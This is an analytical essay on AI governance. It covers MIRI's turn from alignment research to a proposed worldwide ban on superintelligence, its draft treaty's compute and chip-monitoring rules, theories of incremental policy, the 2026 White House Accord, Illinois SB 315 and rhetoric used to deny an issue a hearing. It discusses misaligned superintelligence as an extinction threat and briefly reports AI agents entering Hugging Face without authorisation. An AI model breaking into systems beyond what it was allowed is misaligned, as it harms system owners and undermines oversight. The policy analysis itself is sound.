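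MIRI claims that researchers have no solution to alignment yet and will not find one before superintelligence is built, but it does not claim that alignment is impossible. A ban is attractive on this view because it would give researchers more time. In their book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, limit their warning to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding. (A largely sympathetic *Book Review* (2025) on the forum LessWrong would put "probably" before "dies" in the title.) MIRI also says it would be tragic if humanity never built superintelligence.

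### How MIRI came to favour a ban

*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) recounts several changes of strategy at MIRI. Yudkowsky and two others founded the organisation in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It concentrated on theoretical research from 2013 and on a more engineering-heavy programme from 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed".

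MIRI responded by scaling back its research and spending the next two years looking for another plan, rather than by campaigning for a ban. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone, and that people should prepare for some unforeseen "miracle". In a half-joking post the following April, he advised people to aim for "death with dignity", meaning improving humanity's odds even if they stayed close to zero. According to Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, the obstacles to an international agreement had seemed so large that MIRI still had much more hope for an alignment solution, despite the lack of progress.

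Two things changed in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some at MIRI had expected, which suggested that less time was left for research. The public and policymakers also took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and Bourgon attended a US Senate forum where Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, began by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives both reasons: the organisation had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to halt frontier development. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to.

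MIRI's leaders lost faith in their own research at least two years before they made prohibition their priority, and they made that change only once they thought governments might listen. This suggests that despair about a technical solution is not enough to produce support for a ban. MIRI is also a poor model for a legislature, because it exists only to deal with the danger from AI. When its research failed, its staff could not switch to other problems as legislators can.

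In its communications strategy of May 2024, MIRI gives its new objective as "Shut it Down", meaning that major powers should stop frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI worries that ordinary political bargaining would reduce any legislation to an ineffective compromise. It thinks policymakers will pass strong enough laws only if they believe that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children, so its staff say this bluntly. In the meantime, it asks governments and companies for an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt development if they later decide to.

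Yudkowsky has less patience with intermediate steps. He told the *New York Times* that anything other than an effective treaty would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, on the news site The Decoder, took him to mean that lesser safety work, such as testing models before release, is meaningless. MIRI as an organisation doesn't seem to go that far, since it still supports some alignment research and asks for the off-switch.

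### What the draft agreement would forbid

Kingdon would have advised MIRI to have a proposal ready. Yudkowsky and Soares report that members of both houses of the US Congress asked them for specific legislation, and in response they published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on their book's website. MIRI's technical governance team released a revised version in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains and defends that version. Outside MIRI, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already set out a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, modelled partly on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

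A ban on superintelligence needs a way to tell when a developer is getting close to building it. The book's draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no inspector could safely test for that. MIRI's drafters therefore limit what goes into making an AI system, measured mainly by the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training it.

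| Activity | Rule in the November 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in a monitored facility |
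| Research that would advance general AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify | Monitored or prohibited |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, so the largest training run allowed under these limits would be less than a tenth of that size. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems, for example for medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

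Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Each chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, so breaking the main limit of 10²⁴ operations on unmonitored hardware would take sixteen chips about two years at full capacity. But the same cluster would reach 10²² operations in about a week, so for smaller runs the authorities would depend largely on developers reporting themselves or on informants.

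The research restrictions are probably the most contentious part. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They defend it here because they estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that once took sixteen H100s would take 0.6 of one after three years and 0.2 after four. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so inspectors would eventually have to monitor people's homes. Scher and colleagues think this may be impossible and would be wrong in any case.

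Inspectors would verify the agreement mostly by tracking chips. This is easier than tracking software because Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs. New chips would come under supervision at the factory. To find existing ones, governments would use sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Inspectors with physical access to the large facilities would then check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant research skills, few enough for officials to interview.

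The book's draft called for a 15-seat council that included the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The November version gives control to the United States and China, which would decide unanimously and could admit others later. Scher and colleagues reason that an agreement with fewer decision-makers is easier to adapt, and that these two countries could bring in nearly all the others. They still think the other countries need to take part. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that an agreement between the two without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with targeted cyber or military attacks. A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but the others could act to ensure that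 it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

The restrictions would stay in place until development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades. Their suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include that alignment researchers have been solving relevant problems for years and that there is a consensus that their methods work. The draft therefore has features of both a pause and a prohibition, but is closer to a prohibition in practice because nobody knows whether researchers will ever meet those conditions.

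Scher and colleagues believed that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but they conceded that the political will did not exist. They still said so in the abstract when they published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026. In effect, they have replaced a technical problem that they consider impossible to solve in time with a political problem that remains unsolved. MIRI hopes to reach the agreement in stages, starting with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then secure communication channels and advance notice of major training runs, and only then binding limits.

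### Objections from people who expect alignment to work

A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the book's central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard alignment is. If alignment is tractable, a decades-long ban would give up large benefits to avoid a harm that engineers could have prevented.

Some hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, that more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on, and that researchers may not be able to trust either kind. They accept that the plan might work if developers were much more cautious than they are today. The disagreement is therefore more about how confident people should be before they risk everything on automated research than about whether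 it could succeed.

Other critics worry about the effect of saying that alignment will fail. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's post, accepted for the sake of argument that the odds are terrible but objected that his framing would discourage people from looking for good plans. Its author had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation "had taken a hit" from Yudkowsky's constant predictions that every plan would fail. When Bourgon announced MIRI's new strategy, a commenter predicted that it would achieve little politically but would put people off technical work.

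If these critics are right, claiming that alignment will not arrive in time could help make that true. But their evidence is thin. They cite one prediction and one conversation with an unnamed researcher, and the author who described the conversation was unsure of its wider significance. Pessimism could also have the opposite effect by drawing attention to the field. A commenter discussing Yudkowsky's *TIME* article feared that it would alienate people and wanted faster alignment research instead of a long ban. However, a later comment in the same exchange predicted far more investment in alignment because the article had attracted so much interest.

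There was disagreement within MIRI too. A footnote to Bourgon's announcement describes a colleague who thought research was still the organisation's main strength, and that MIRI should concentrate on technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards. On this view, pessimism about aligning superintelligence is a reason to change the kind of research MIRI does rather than to stop doing research.

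People who want gradual regulation object to MIRI's tone as well as its conclusion. Scott Alexander writes in his *Book Review* (2025) that they believe moderation keeps them on good terms with government, academia and industry, while MIRI believes the public is tired of cautious language and might respond to a plain warning. He notes that each side thinks its honest opinion is also better public relations. Neither belief is much use as evidence until someone tests both messages on the same audience.

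### Supporters who do not need to despair

Some people would favour strict limits even if alignment were easy. An aligned system would still do what its owner wanted, and its owner might want to attack a power grid or take over a country. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also reduce the risks of mass unemployment, war and extreme concentrations of power, so people may support it without worrying about misalignment. They think world leaders would probably want years to deal with these problems even if alignment were solved quickly. One commenter on Bourgon's announcement wanted no smarter-than-human AI until humanity had outgrown war and selfishness, and expected that to take at least a century and possibly forever.

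Others want limits simply because experts are worried. A reader of Yudkowsky's article sent it to four friends who did not work on AI. One could not really see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought the experts' concern was reason enough to slow development drastically. Another wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought. Two anecdotes from an internet forum cannot show what voters think, but neither friend needed to believe that alignment was hopeless to support some restriction.

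This makes redirection harder to detect. If a legislature votes to ban superintelligence, some members may be thinking about jobs and others about national security. To show that despair over alignment led to the vote, a researcher would need evidence that members had previously preferred a technical solution and changed their minds when they lost hope in it. MIRI's history provides this kind of evidence, but only about MIRI.

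### When despair leads to a ban and when it leads to neglect

A small calculation shows how the same loss of hope can lead to either result. All the numbers are invented for illustration. Let p be the chance that a technical programme works, q the chance that governments adopt a ban and it holds, and V = 100 the harm avoided if the danger is averted. The programme costs 15 and the ban costs 25, so the options are worth:

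- technical programme: pV − 15
- ban: (1 − p)qV − 25
- ignoring the issue: 0

The ban's value includes the factor 1 − p because the calculation counts a ban as preventing only the harm that the technical programme would have failed to prevent.

| p | q | Technical programme | Ban | Best single option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 45 | −9 | Technical programme |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | −10 | 13 | Ban |
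| 0.05 | 0.2 | −10 | −6 | Ignore the issue |

When p falls from 0.6 to 0.05 and q stays at 0.4, the ban goes from a waste of effort to the best choice. If q is 0.2, the same fall in p raises the ban's value from −17 to −6, which is still worse than doing nothing. Despair over alignment therefore always makes a ban look better in this example, but with p at 0.05, officials will drop the issue unless they think q is above about 0.26. MIRI's history fits this pattern fairly well. Its estimate of p was already very low in 2021, but it campaigned for a ban only after its estimate of q had risen.

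The example treats p and q as independent, but they probably are not. A ban gives researchers more time, so it should raise p. This is much of why MIRI wants one, and a ban and a research programme can therefore be worth more together than apart. Even if p and q were independent, a government might want both. If p were 0.3 and q were 0.4, the programme would be worth 15 and the ban would add another 3.

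Talking about the danger can also change q. MIRI thinks leaders will agree to a ban once they understand that alignment is not on course, so the message that lowers p would also raise q. But leaders may also hear that rival companies and states will never stop, which would lower q. A researcher who argues at one hearing that alignment is not on course and that rivals will never stop may persuade the committee to move on to another issue.

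The size of V also matters a great deal. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments act. If V were 10,000 and the costs stayed the same, a ban would be worth attempting at p = 0.05 as long as q was above about 0.3%, and ignoring the issue would be very hard to justify. However, officials do not necessarily count harm this way. A minister who mainly expects credit or blame before the next election may act as if V were quite small.

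The harm from a ban is not fixed at 25 either. Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and some readers replied that bombing one in China could start a nuclear war. A ban that led to such a war could do far more harm than a failed research programme.

Finally, the example includes only two ways to act. If a modest measure, such as a duty to report accidents, cost 2 and had a 5% chance of averting the harm when the technical programme failed, it would be worth 2.75 in the last row of the table. That is a small gain, but it is better than ignoring the issue, even for officials who have given up on both alignment and a ban.

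## The case that unsolved problems are managed by partial measures

Governments spend much of their time on problems nobody expects them to solve, such as crime, traffic and drug addiction. *Coping, taming or solving* (Daviter, 2017) quotes Wildavsky's remark that policy problems are "not so much solved as alleviated, superseded, transformed, and otherwise dropped from view". For example, a council that had given up on pumping out a flooded road and could not agree to close it would buy a depth gauge and move on to other business. If Wildavsky was right, lacking a solution is normal for a public problem, so it cannot explain why officials ignore some problems and not others.

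### Lindblom's root and branch methods

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known defence of partial measures in *The Science of 'Muddling Through'* (1959). He imagined an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. She could rank every value that inflation affects, including full employment, business profits and small savings, and then score every possible policy against the whole list, even the abolition of all prices and markets or the removal of all public controls. Or she could simply aim to keep prices level, consider one or two other goals such as employment, and disregard the rest. She would then compare the few policies that came to mind, most of them small variations on existing policy, and choose one, expecting to return to the subject when it only partly worked.

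Lindblom called one approach to policymaking the root method, because it goes back to fundamentals every time, and another the branch method, because it grows out of current policy. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a page of teaching notes, compares the two.

| | Root method | Branch method |
|---|---|---|
| Values | The administrator settles her goals before she compares policies | She works out what she wants while comparing policies |
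| Means and ends | She fixes the ends, then looks for means | She considers both together, because she cannot really separate them |
| Test of a good policy | It is the best means to the chosen ends | Analysts agree on it, even if they disagree about the ends |
| Analysis | She takes every important factor into account | She leaves out important outcomes, alternatives and values |
| Theory | She often relies on it heavily | She relies mostly on one comparison after another |

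Lindblom thought the branch method was the only one administrators could carry out on a complicated problem, even though it looks worse in theory. Nobody has the time or information for the root method, so anyone who attempts it leaves things out without choosing which. He later called the result "ill-considered, often accidental incompleteness". The effects of small departures from existing policy are also easier to predict, because officials have experience of something similar. If officials get a change wrong, the mistake is likely to be small and they can correct it in the next round.

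An administrator who ignores important values may do harm without noticing. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, Lindblom answered that every important interest has a watchdog that will object, and that bargaining among the watchdogs takes more values into account than any single planner could. This is probably the weakest part of his case, because somebody has to organise and pay a watchdog. Most people whom a future AI system might harm have never heard of the danger, while the companies that want to build it already employ lobbyists.

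Lindblom's test of a good policy matters most for problems without a solution. One councillor may support the depth gauge because it could save lives, and another because it could protect the council from lawsuits. Both can vote for it without having to show that it will stop the flooding. A partial measure can therefore satisfy Kingdon's requirement for an available alternative when nobody has a complete solution.

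### Wicked problems and three ways to handle them

In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, contrasted "wicked" problems with "tame" ones such as solving an equation. A tame problem may be very hard, but people who solve it know they have finished, which nobody can know about a problem like poverty. Hoppe and Turnbull list Rittel and Webber's ten properties of wicked problems in *The politicality of problem structuring*. For example, nobody can state such a problem definitively, no test shows once and for all whether a solution worked, and each problem is a symptom of another. Each solution is also a "one-shot operation", because planners cannot learn by trial and error.

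Wicked problems and unsolvable problems are different. Technical alignment could turn out to be a tame problem with no solution, like squaring the circle with ruler and compass, which was proved impossible in 1882. Even if alignment worked, a country would still face the wicked problem of how much risk from AI it should accept and who should decide.

Hoppe and Turnbull dislike the word "wicked". They think a problem is a judgement people make about a situation, so the same situation can seem hopelessly complex at one time and routine at another, depending on what people know and who has the power to define the problem. If they are right, officials who call AI risk unsolvable are partly describing their own knowledge and politics.

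Daviter distinguishes three strategies for wicked problems. One is to try to solve the whole problem, usually by bringing together every relevant department and interest group. For the underpass, this might mean a flood strategy for the whole river basin. Daviter thinks such efforts tend to ask too much of governments, partly because nobody says how much progress would be enough.

Taming means taking a manageable part of the problem and giving it to a body that already has the expertise. The council could hand the underpass to the roads department, which would treat it as a matter of signs. Taming is quick and easy to administer, but officials may not choose the part that matters. Daviter's example is the decision to treat drug use as a crime, which produces many arrests without showing that the problem has been solved. He quotes a 1967 warning that after taming, "the wicked problem no longer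 shows its teeth before it bites".

Coping is the same approach as Lindblom's. Several organizations try overlapping and perhaps inconsistent measures and revise them based on the results, without first agreeing on a final goal. For example, the roads department puts up a sign, the school changes its bus route, and the fire service buys a boat. Daviter does not think any of the three strategies is always best.

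### Weick's small wins

In *Small Wins* (1984), the organisational psychologist Karl Weick argued that people make a social problem harder to deal with when they define it on a vast scale. The scale agitates them, which makes their thinking less flexible, and they come to feel that nothing in their power would make a difference. He advised them to look for small wins, and defined a small win as "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance".

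One of Weick's examples was William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency. Ruckelshaus began in 1970 by threatening Atlanta, Cleveland and Detroit with legal action over water pollution, and left other environmental problems for later. Weick thought that a result like this attracts allies, discourages opponents and makes the next step easier to see.

If Weick is right, telling a legislator that everyone will die will probably make her feel unable to act. MIRI issues its blunt warnings on the opposite assumption. Weick supported his view with historical cases he chose himself and with laboratory research on stress, but he did not test whether people do more when the same problem is described as vast or as modest.

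He also accepted that small wins do not build steadily toward one goal, since each one changes the situation and the next opportunity may lie in another direction. A legislature could pass several small measures on fake images and chatbots for children without getting closer to dealing with superintelligence.

### How to recognise a placebo

Some partial measures show that a government is concerned about a problem but leave its causes alone. The political scientist Allan McConnell calls these placebo policies. In *The use of placebo policies to escape from policy traps* (2020), he argued that they help politicians who are under pressure to act on a problem they cannot realistically solve. If he is right, problems that experts call unsolvable should attract more placebo policies than most.

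The sponsors' motives are a poor guide to whether a measure is a placebo, because a cynical minister can pass a useful law and a sincere one can pass a useless one. It is more informative to ask four questions about the measure:

- Does it make anybody whose behaviour contributes to the harm behave differently?
- Can people outside the organisations it covers find out whether it is working?
- Does anything happen to an organisation that ignores it?
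- Does it make a stronger measure easier later, for example by collecting information, training inspectors or fixing a date for review?

For muddling through well, the University of Utah's notes similarly recommend building measures of success and review points into a programme. A depth gauge does well on the first question if drivers turn back when they read it, while a Flood Awareness Week probably does badly on all four.

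### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an executive order issued the same day directed federal officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the Accord is about advanced AI in general, despite its title.

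The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and will ensure that the models do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will also assess them. A committee of the company's board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any faults.

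Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a method of testing. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called the pact "morally binding". But CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a 3 December meeting with officials, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January.

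The Accord assumes that companies can align their models, or at least correct any failure they find. Its preamble calls for controls to ensure that the technology "behaves as intended" and that companies promptly resolve any issues. None of the four commitments covers an issue that nobody knows how to resolve, and none requires a company to stop training. In Daviter's terms, this is taming, because the signatories have turned an open scientific question into a matter of internal controls and audits, which large companies already know how to organise.

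The Accord may do some good. In July, many AI agents entered the online platform Hugging Face without authorisation, so the promise to monitor for break-ins addresses something that has already happened. But the auditors will report to each company's own board, companies face no penalty for ignoring them, and developers already test their own models. The most promising feature is probably a sentence saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". However, the administration has preferred what Trump called "tremendous self-policing" to sweeping federal legislation, and it can now point to the Accord when others ask for more. Without published audit results or a law to follow it, the Accord would look much more like a placebo than a first step.

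### Illinois SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) explains that it covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, these large developers must publish a framework describing how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also have an independent third party audit their compliance with it every year. The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general receive the full report, and the public gets a redacted summary. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

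The developer hires the auditor, as under the Accord. But the Act sets standards for auditors' expertise and forbids financial conflicts of interest, according to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), which reprints a statement by the state's Senate Republicans. The attorney general can ask a court to fine a developer as much as $1 million the first time it breaks the law, and as much as $3 million each time after that. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity may be the more serious penalty.

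Illinois legislators more or less followed the branch method. California had enacted a similar law in September 2025 and New York in December, and Illinois copied most of what they required. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York required one independent audit, when a developer first became large enough for its law to apply. Illinois made the audit annual. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, which may be enough to set a national standard without Congress.

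Under the Act, an auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework. A developer can therefore comply even if nobody can solve alignment, at least for superintelligent systems. It could pass every year without any method that would work on a system much more capable than its staff. This standard also limits what the audits can achieve, because a vague framework is easier to comply with. TechNet, an industry group, raised a different objection, that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

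SB 315 is still closer to a real first step than the Accord. Officials outside the company will see the full audit, a company that breaks the law can be fined, and the incident reports will give later legislators evidence they lack today. Congress is already showing signs of a next step. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a federal bill so that it would override only weaker state laws and would require audits where AI systems help build their successors.

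SB 315 shows that legislators will act on a danger without a complete solution, since the state legislature debated and passed reporting and audit duties aimed at catastrophic harm. But it is weak evidence against the neglect view, which concerns what legislators do once they believe that no solution is coming. There is no sign that the bill's sponsors had given up on a technical solution. Daniel Didech, who sponsored it in the state's House, talked about a mass shooting, an attack on a water utility and a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. He compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, which he said governments had made trustworthy "by building safeguards". He seems to have supported a partial measure because he expected it to work.

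### Fast change and irreversible harm

The Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror replied to Lindblom in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964). He argued that small steps make sense only when existing policy is fairly satisfactory and neither the problem nor the means of dealing with it change much. When conditions change fast, experience with the last policy is a poor guide to the next one. Dror also worried that Lindblom had given officials who dislike change a respectable excuse for avoiding it.

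AI fits Dror's conditions poorly. Illinois will not require its first audits until almost 18 months after the governor signed the Act. If algorithms keep improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues estimate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in July 2026 would take about 2 × 10²⁵ by January 2028. A new developer could then train an equally capable model without coming under the Act. National Law Review expects the threshold to capture more companies as computing gets cheaper and models grow, which may also happen. If both happen, the largest developers would stay covered while smaller ones built systems that legislators had once thought dangerous enough to regulate.

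Lindblom answered his critics in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979) by pointing out that many small steps in quick succession can change policy faster than an occasional big reform. Three US governors signed laws on advanced AI within about ten months, which is some support for this, though the laws are modest and very similar.

Irreversible harm is a more serious difficulty, because muddling through depends on surviving one's mistakes. Daviter accepts that incremental adjustment may be a bad idea if it risks irreversible damage. He also cites an argument that coping is most reasonable when officials understand their options fairly well, errors do limited harm, and someone can monitor the results.

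A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose each measure a government tries has a 30% chance of working, and it has time to try five in sequence. If failures do no lasting harm, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. With time for only two, it is 51%, which is Dror's point about speed. Now suppose each failure carries a 20% chance of a disaster that ends the process. The government gets another attempt only if the last one failed harmlessly, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. Over five attempts, its chance of success is 0.3 × (1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + 0.56³ + 0.56⁴), or about 64%, and its chance of disaster is about 30%. If every failure is a disaster, the government gets only one attempt, and its chance of success is 30%.

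An incrementalist could reply that most failures before superintelligence will be survivable, and that governments can learn from them. The numbers above do not account for this learning, which would make later attempts more likely to work. The Hugging Face incident was one such failure, and a warning. However, lessons from weaker systems may not apply to superintelligent ones.

A better reply is that a comprehensive plan faces the same difficulty. Nobody has tried a worldwide halt to AI development either, and MIRI hopes to reach one in stages. The practical question, then, is which small steps to take first. In *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (2012), Kelly Levin and colleagues took up this question for climate change, where time is running out and the people causing the harm are also the ones who have to stop it. They recommended modest measures that are hard to reverse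 and gain supporters as they spread.

For AI, this would favour steps that a government could build on in an emergency. A government that later decided to halt training would need to know where the large computing clusters were, so a register of them would be useful even though it would do nothing to align a superintelligent system.

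## “Nothing can be done” as a tactic of opponents

People can oppose a register of computing clusters while agreeing that AI is dangerous, by arguing that nothing a government does will make any difference. This claim may be sincere, and it may be right, but it is also convenient for anyone who wants the subject dropped.

### Issues that never come up

Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, argued that researchers who study only decisions miss part of how power works. Robert Dahl had studied who got their way on several issues in New Haven, Connecticut, and concluded that no single elite ran the city. Bachrach and Baratz replied that a powerful group may never need to win a vote if it can confine politics to issues that do not threaten it. They later called the result a non-decision.

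One of their examples is a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then stays silent. He may be afraid of looking disloyal, or expect nobody to agree with him. He may also think the university would shelve any remedy he proposed. If so, his belief that speaking up was futile kept the issue off the agenda without anyone having to argue against him.

Crenson (1971), in *The un-politics of air pollution*, looked for non-decisions in American cities. He compared Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962. Gary depended on one company, U.S. Steel, while East Chicago had several large employers. U.S. Steel hardly campaigned. Its managers agreed that pollution was bad but did nothing, and local politicians seem to have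 held back because they expected the company to object. Crenson then analysed interviews with local leaders in 51 cities and found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

Silence is hard to interpret, however. People in Gary may have cared more about their jobs than about their air. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept of a non-decision does not distinguish covert control from a general bias in a community's values and procedures. If a legislature never discusses a ban on superintelligence, its members may be afraid of the AI companies, or they may have concluded that a ban would not work.

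### Agenda denial strategies

Open opposition is easier to study. In 1997 Roger Cobb and Marc Howard Ross published seven case studies of agenda denial. *Analyzing the Network Neutrality Debate Through Awareness of Agenda Denial* (Cherry, 2007) summarises the strategies they described, in order of cost to the opponents who use them.

| Cost | What opponents do | Typical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Refuse to recognise the problem or the people raising it | Deny that it exists; call it an isolated incident |
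| Medium (attack) | Discredit the group, or discredit the issue if the group is too respectable | Question the leaders' ethics; say the market should deal with it; raise fears about the proposal |
| Medium (symbolic placation) | Admit the problem but block the proposed solution | Set up a commission; postpone; deal visibly with one small part |
| High | Threaten or use force | Threaten boycotts, lawsuits or violence |

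Cobb and Ross assumed that opponents start with the lowest-cost strategy and move to higher-cost ones only when it fails. Medium-cost strategies were the most common in their cases. Only one case involved high-cost strategies, in which opponents of the abortion pill RU 486 threatened its European producers with boycotts and violence.

The claim that no feasible solution exists is closest to symbolic placation, because the speaker admits the problem but blocks the remedy. It goes further than setting up a commission, though. A council that sets up a commission on the underpass implies that a solution may exist, and runs the risk that the commission will find one. A councillor who says that nothing will work needs no commission and avoids that risk. *Shaping perceptions* (Dijkhuizen, 2018), which collects 45 forms of strategic behaviour in agenda setting, treats raising suspicion about a solution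 as a goal in its own right, separate from denying the problem or disqualifying the people behind it.

"Nothing can be done" does not seem to be opponents' usual argument. In Cobb and Ross's cases, the most common argument was that the private sector should solve the problem. Opponents also often said the proposal would be costly or unfair. Cherry found much the same in the dispute over network neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow particular services.

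### Futility, perversity and jeopardy

The economist Albert Hirschman described the logic of such arguments in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He found that opponents of the French Revolution, wider voting rights and the welfare state all relied on the same three theses.

| Thesis | The underpass | A ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Futility: the action will make no difference | The water will get in whatever the council does | Somebody will build it anyway |
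| Perversity: the action will make the same problem worse | Drivers will trust the pump, and more of them will drown | Only the least careful developers will carry on |
| Jeopardy: the action will endanger something valuable that people already have | The pump will cost the town its library | Inspectors will end up searching private homes |

In the calculation about MIRI's choice between research and a ban, the futility argument is that q, the chance that a ban is adopted and holds, is zero. The perversity argument is that the ban does harm even before counting its costs, and the jeopardy argument is that those costs are far above 25.

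Hirschman noticed that the futility and perversity arguments somewhat conflict. Someone who argues perversity thinks society reacts strongly to policy, while someone who argues futility thinks it hardly reacts at all. Arguments about China often switch between the two. "China would build it anyway" is a futility claim, but "China would build it first, and with fewer precautions" is a perversity claim. The futility claim is easier to refute, because it is enough to show that a ban would delay development by five years. Refuting the perversity claim also requires showing that those years would be safer.

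### Climate delay arguments

Researchers have studied futility claims most closely in climate politics. *Mapping Emerging Climate Misinformation Playbooks in the Global South* (2026) recounts Jeffrey Mazo's four stages of denial. People first deny that the climate is changing, then that humans are the cause, then that the effects are harmful, and finally that the problem can realistically be fixed. John Cook later replaced the last stage with the claims that experts are unreliable and that climate solutions will not work.

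*Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) lists 12 arguments used to justify doing little about climate change without denying it. It sorts them into four groups: redirecting responsibility, pushing solutions that change little, emphasising the downsides of policy, and surrender. The surrender group contains "change is impossible", the claim that politics, society or human nature will defeat any strong policy, and "doomism", the claim that catastrophe is already certain. The paper classes the argument that other countries emit more, which it calls whataboutism, as redirecting responsibility.

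Lamb and colleagues drew up their list of arguments from their own knowledge as social scientists, then refined it using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and media reports from four countries. They acknowledge that they did not measure how often people use these arguments or whether the arguments work, and that people may make them in good faith.

In *Beyond denial* (2026), Rhodes and Kulin surveyed 1,580 Americans about beliefs matching the 12 arguments. Their DeSmog article on the results, *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn’t Denial* (2026), identifies whataboutism as the most influential. Only about a third of respondents agreed with it, but those who did were significantly less likely to support climate policies. Rhodes and Kulin also single out two other arguments as powerful: that policy should be voluntary and that it would hurt poorer people.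 Neither belongs to the surrender family. People who expected technology to play a central role were more likely to support climate policy.

These are correlations from a single survey. A person who dislikes carbon taxes for other reasons may adopt whatever argument against them is in circulation, so "influential" is too strong.

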